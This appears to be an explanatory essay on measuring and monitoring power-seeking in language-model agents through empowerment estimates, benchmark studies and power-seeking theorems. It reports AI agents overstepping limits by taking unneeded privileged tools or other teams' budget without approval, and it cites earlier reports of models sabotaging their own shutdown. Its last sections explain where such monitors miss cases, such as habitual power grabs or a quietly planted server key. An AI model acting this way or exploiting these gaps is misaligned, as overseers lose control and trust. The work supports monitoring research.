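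Restoring a simulator's state can also restore its seed, the saved value from which many simulators compute their random numbers. Each button will then produce the same "random" pattern after every restore. If the four buttons use different amounts of random numbers, each will have its own pattern, and an agent with no control will seem to have 2 bits of empowerment. To prevent this, the researchers need to change the seed each time they restore the state.

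Saved copies can also restore too little. A copy of a shop doesn't include the live websites it links to or the people who answer its emails, so some of the differences between repeats may come from changes outside the copy.

Researchers who impose one action at a time can miss control that takes several steps. A username has no effect on access unless the right password follows it. If researchers impose the username and then random text, they will conclude that the username does nothing. They can impose whole sequences instead, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with length.

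Trivial control, such as a choice between error messages, passes this check easily.

### Control over something that matters

More options don't always mean more power. In Song and colleagues' example, someone negotiating a salary may be better off with one strong job offer than with several poor ones. So once researchers have established that an agent has an effect, they still have to look at what it affects.

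Researchers checking a high empowerment reading in a text environment can start by deleting echoes of the agent's own words and replacing every error message with the same word. A better approach is to ignore the text and compare the underlying records, such as account balances, permission lists and database contents, before and after the action. Researchers should then repeat the test in the real system, or in a faithful copy if the action could do harm, because a simulator may grant requests that the real system would refuse.

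Other people's options have to be measured separately from the agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent changes the password on a control panel with four settings and leaves the panel on one setting for good. Its later choices never vary, so its effective empowerment over the panel is zero, but the owner has gone from 2 bits of control to none. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

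A record of the final result may not show what authority an agent used to reach it. To change an employee's listed manager, an agent could submit an ordinary personnel form or rewrite the database directly and skip the usual checks. The database entry might look the same either way, so researchers would have to record which permissions the agent used as well as what it changed.

Deleting text can remove evidence of an agent's power. If the agent's power lies in persuading people, it exercises control through the words it writes, so those words are the evidence. An error message can also matter, because it can reveal a password. Whoever lists what matters may leave something out.

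### Choosing an act for its control

An agent may gain real power over something important because its task required it, because another method failed, or because it misunderstood its instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that earlier studies reported high rates of AI models sabotaging their own shutdown, but a follow-up attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

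Researchers can separate these explanations by offering the agent another act that is just as useful for the task but brings less control. If the agent still tends to choose the act that brings more control, the task alone doesn't explain the choice.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 such choices into a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more authority than the task needs. Yang and colleagues kept an ordinary tool only if two language models judged it sufficient, and then had human reviewers check the scenarios. They also removed scenarios whose wording made the powerful tools look more attractive. The tools are simulated, so the results may not carry over exactly to working systems.

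Whether a model uses a powerful tool depends heavily on whether the ordinary tools work the first time. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on a version of the benchmark where each ordinary tool fails once with a temporary error and works on the next try. Depending on the model, between 0.2% and 12.9% of first calls went to a powerful tool, but the share of scenarios in which the model used one at some point ranged from 7.9% to 87.7%. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2.6% and 87.3%.

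After an ordinary tool fails, the options no longer look equally useful to the agent, so its next choice may reflect a wish to finish the task. The first tool call is better evidence of a preference for power, and most of these models show little sign of one there.

Parkinson and colleagues also labelled each tool with its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. With these labels, seven of the eight models became less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and the eighth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, already rarely did so. Labels giving each tool's response time had no such benefit, and with them DeepSeek-v3.2's rate rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. The effect of the privilege and cost labels is some evidence against a preference for power, since an agent looking for power could have used them to find it, although a model hiding such a preference would also avoid tools with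 a warning on them. The rise for DeepSeek illustrates that irrelevant wording can change an agent's choices, so a single comparison between two tools proves little.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues instead varied how useful the more powerful act was. In one of their seven tasks, an agent has to stop a cloud service from running out of budget. It can scale down services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Other versions of the task permit this shortcut, and one of those also makes it useless. An agent that wants control for its own sake should still take the shortcut when it doesn't help with the task.

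Across ten models and 1,680 runs, the rate of shortcuts and similar behaviour was 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the permitted route was blocked, but telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. Many of these agents apparently broke a rule to finish the job, which is dangerous in itself but doesn't require a desire for power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes the type of action, not its cause.

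Another approach is to work out the least access a task requires and look for anything beyond it. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar did this in *SysAdmin* (2026) with seven models acting as administrators of a Linux computer. For example, if the task is to create an account that can only read log files, the agent shouldn't also give itself full control without a password. After correcting their automated judge against human labels, they estimated power-seeking rates between 0 and about 5% per model. The judge also flagged every case where they had explicitly prompted a model to seek power, so it probably wasn't missing open power-seeking, though subtler cases could be harder to detect.

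All these tests can miss an agent that recognises a test and behaves well until it is over, or a preference that appears only when there is much more power to gain. They can also produce false positives. An agent may pick a powerful tool because of its name or out of habit, which would look like power-seeking if the researchers had failed to make the options equal in every other way.

### What power-seeking theorems add

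Several mathematical results appear to show that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power. If they do, a high empowerment reading would be reason to suspect power-seeking even without separate evidence of the agent's motive.

The best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or go through a door and then choose between two rooms. The three outcomes can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome is one of the rooms. So for most rankings, the agent should go through the door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define "power" as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals, and show that states that offer more options tend to have more of it.

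Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. One of his objections is that an agent may not do what would help it reach a goal. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise turn down power that would serve one of them.

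Another problem is that designers don't pick a ranking at random, so four out of six rankings favouring the door doesn't mean that an agent probably will. Designers may be bad at giving an agent the goals they intend, but Thorstad points out that this needs its own argument. His thought experiment replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there and stay, which would be an easy way to make them harmless. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to look at how agents value particular states, and can't predict their behaviour from the number of states alone.

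An empowerment estimate would also be misleading in Dreamland. If an agent there could move to any of 1,024 states in one step, it would have 10 bits of empowerment but no influence on anyone outside.

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Monitoring is meant to catch much smaller things, such as an agent giving itself access it doesn't need, so some of his objections matter less here. He argues that these theorems give little direct support to the claim that AI agents will seek power, but he doesn't show that the agents won't, and he leaves open whether less formal arguments support the claim better. For a particular agent, behavioural tests like those above are better evidence than a count of possible goals.

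### The login experiment

Song and colleagues present their login experiment as a case study of power-seeking. They removed the automatic login from a practice shop's administration site, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password before starting its task. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step managed to log in in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did in 182 runs, nor did GPT-4o without the memory, which had only 20 runs.

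The readings, averaged first within each run, were 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for invalid ones. The gap of 0.362 bits is too large to be ordinary variation between runs (p < 0.001), and a constant error in the estimator would cancel out of the comparison. But the p-value doesn't account for coincidences that the estimator memorised in training, and Song and colleagues don't report a shuffled comparison or results on held-out runs. For the first premise, the evidence is therefore fairly good that the two kinds of attempt differ, but weaker for the size of either reading.

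It's also unclear whether a monitor could pick out the valid login attempts from all the agent's other actions, because Song and colleagues compared them only with invalid attempts. Pooled across runs, the valid attempts averaged 0.365 bits. GPT-4o's average across all its actions on the ordinary version of the same site was 0.455 bits. The setups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that logging in may not have had an unusually high reading.

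The second premise holds in this case, because we already know that the login page opens the administration panel only when the details are valid. It's less certain that the readings measure that effect, since a valid username scored higher than a valid password, and a hidden common cause could explain why. Restoring the login page and trying valid and invalid details in random order would settle whether they do. The third premise also holds, because access to an administration panel is a real permission.

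The fourth premise has no support. The agent had to log in to do its task, and its instructions gave the address of the page with the login details, though the paper calls that page hidden. By Azarm and colleagues' standard, the agent took nothing beyond what it needed.

The agent typed an invalid password 265 times and a valid one 244 times. Presumably it was trying to log in every time, so its motive was the same, but the empowerment readings were very different. EELMA separated successful logins from failed ones, which is useful for detecting that an agent has gained access but doesn't show that the agent tends to seek it.

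Song and colleagues write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking, but in the caption to a chart of these results they write that effective empowerment "can detect pivotal power-seeking behaviors". The experiment supports the first, more cautious statement.

A modified experiment could test for power-seeking. The researchers could give the agent two sets of login details, one for an account with just enough access for the task and one for a full administrator account, and vary the order in which they appear. They could also include tasks that need no login. If the agent kept choosing the administrator account, or kept logging in without a reason, that would be evidence of power-seeking that the original experiment couldn't provide.

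### Readings as a first screen

Nobody can run all these checks on every action of every agent. A more realistic use of empowerment readings is to choose which runs to examine more closely, and Song and colleagues propose them for "preliminary screening".

MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, a project plan from the research programme in which EELMA began, explains why empowerment estimates are attractive for monitoring. Most monitors need a list of warning signs, but an empowerment estimate could pick up a kind of increase in an agent's privileges that nobody had thought to list. It would also need few extra resources. Song and colleagues estimate that, on the practice websites, training EELMA took about 5% of the resources used to collect the runs.

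The main difficulty is that power-seeking may be rare. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 runs involve power-seeking, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises about 200 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. The table shows how this percentage changes if power-seeking is more common.

| Power-seeking runs in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
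|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 70% |

The last row is close to the 5.1% rate that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found for their broader category of behaviour, but they built every task around a tempting shortcut. The first row may be more realistic for everyday use.

A monitor can be useful even if 96% of its alarms are false. Reviewers who read the 209 runs it flagged would find 9 cases of power-seeking, compared with an expected 0.2 in 209 runs chosen at random. But it is a mistake to treat an alarm as a confirmed case, for example by reporting that 2% of an agent's runs showed power-seeking when the monitor only flagged 2% of them.

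A second check on the flagged runs would help a great deal. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms (these rates are also invented). About 8 real cases and 4 false alarms would remain, so two-thirds of the alarms would now be correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Running a similar estimator again would probably repeat the false alarms, whereas restoring the saved state would remove those due to noise. It would not remove alarms about error messages, which would have to be checked against the underlying records.

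A run with real power-seeking can also get a low reading and go unexamined. Noise can cause a neural estimator to miss control, and even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment can be low if the agent's behaviour hardly varies.

If an act leads to an outcome that nothing else produces, the reading for that single act is

log₂ (1/p)

where p is the probability that the agent takes it in that state. An act that the agent takes 1% of the time gets 6.6 bits, one that it takes half the time gets 1 bit, and one that it always takes gets zero. An agent that seizes administrator access at every opportunity would therefore look harmless. If it did so 99% of the time, its average reading for that choice could be no more than 0.08 bits, by the upper limit that Ellis and colleagues give. A monitor of this kind is better at finding acts that are unusual for an agent than at finding bad habits.

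Access that an agent gains but doesn't use is also easy to miss. The MATS plan predicts that an agent's empowerment will rise once it has new privileges, but effective empowerment may not change until the agent uses them.

Delay causes a similar problem. With the discount factor of 0.9 from Song and colleagues' games, only about one in 200 of the sampled later observations is from 50 or more steps ahead. If an agent quietly adds its own key to a server so that it can return later, this might barely affect the reading. If it returns in a different run, the record won't include the effect at all.

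Reviewers shouldn't clear a run on a low reading alone. They can check some unflagged runs at random, but with one missed case among nearly 9,800 runs they would probably not find it. It would be more efficient to plant known cases, as Azarm and colleagues did with their prompted models, and count how many the monitor flags. The planted cases should include an agent that always takes the most powerful tool and one that gains access without using it, since a monitor based on effective empowerment is most likely to miss these.
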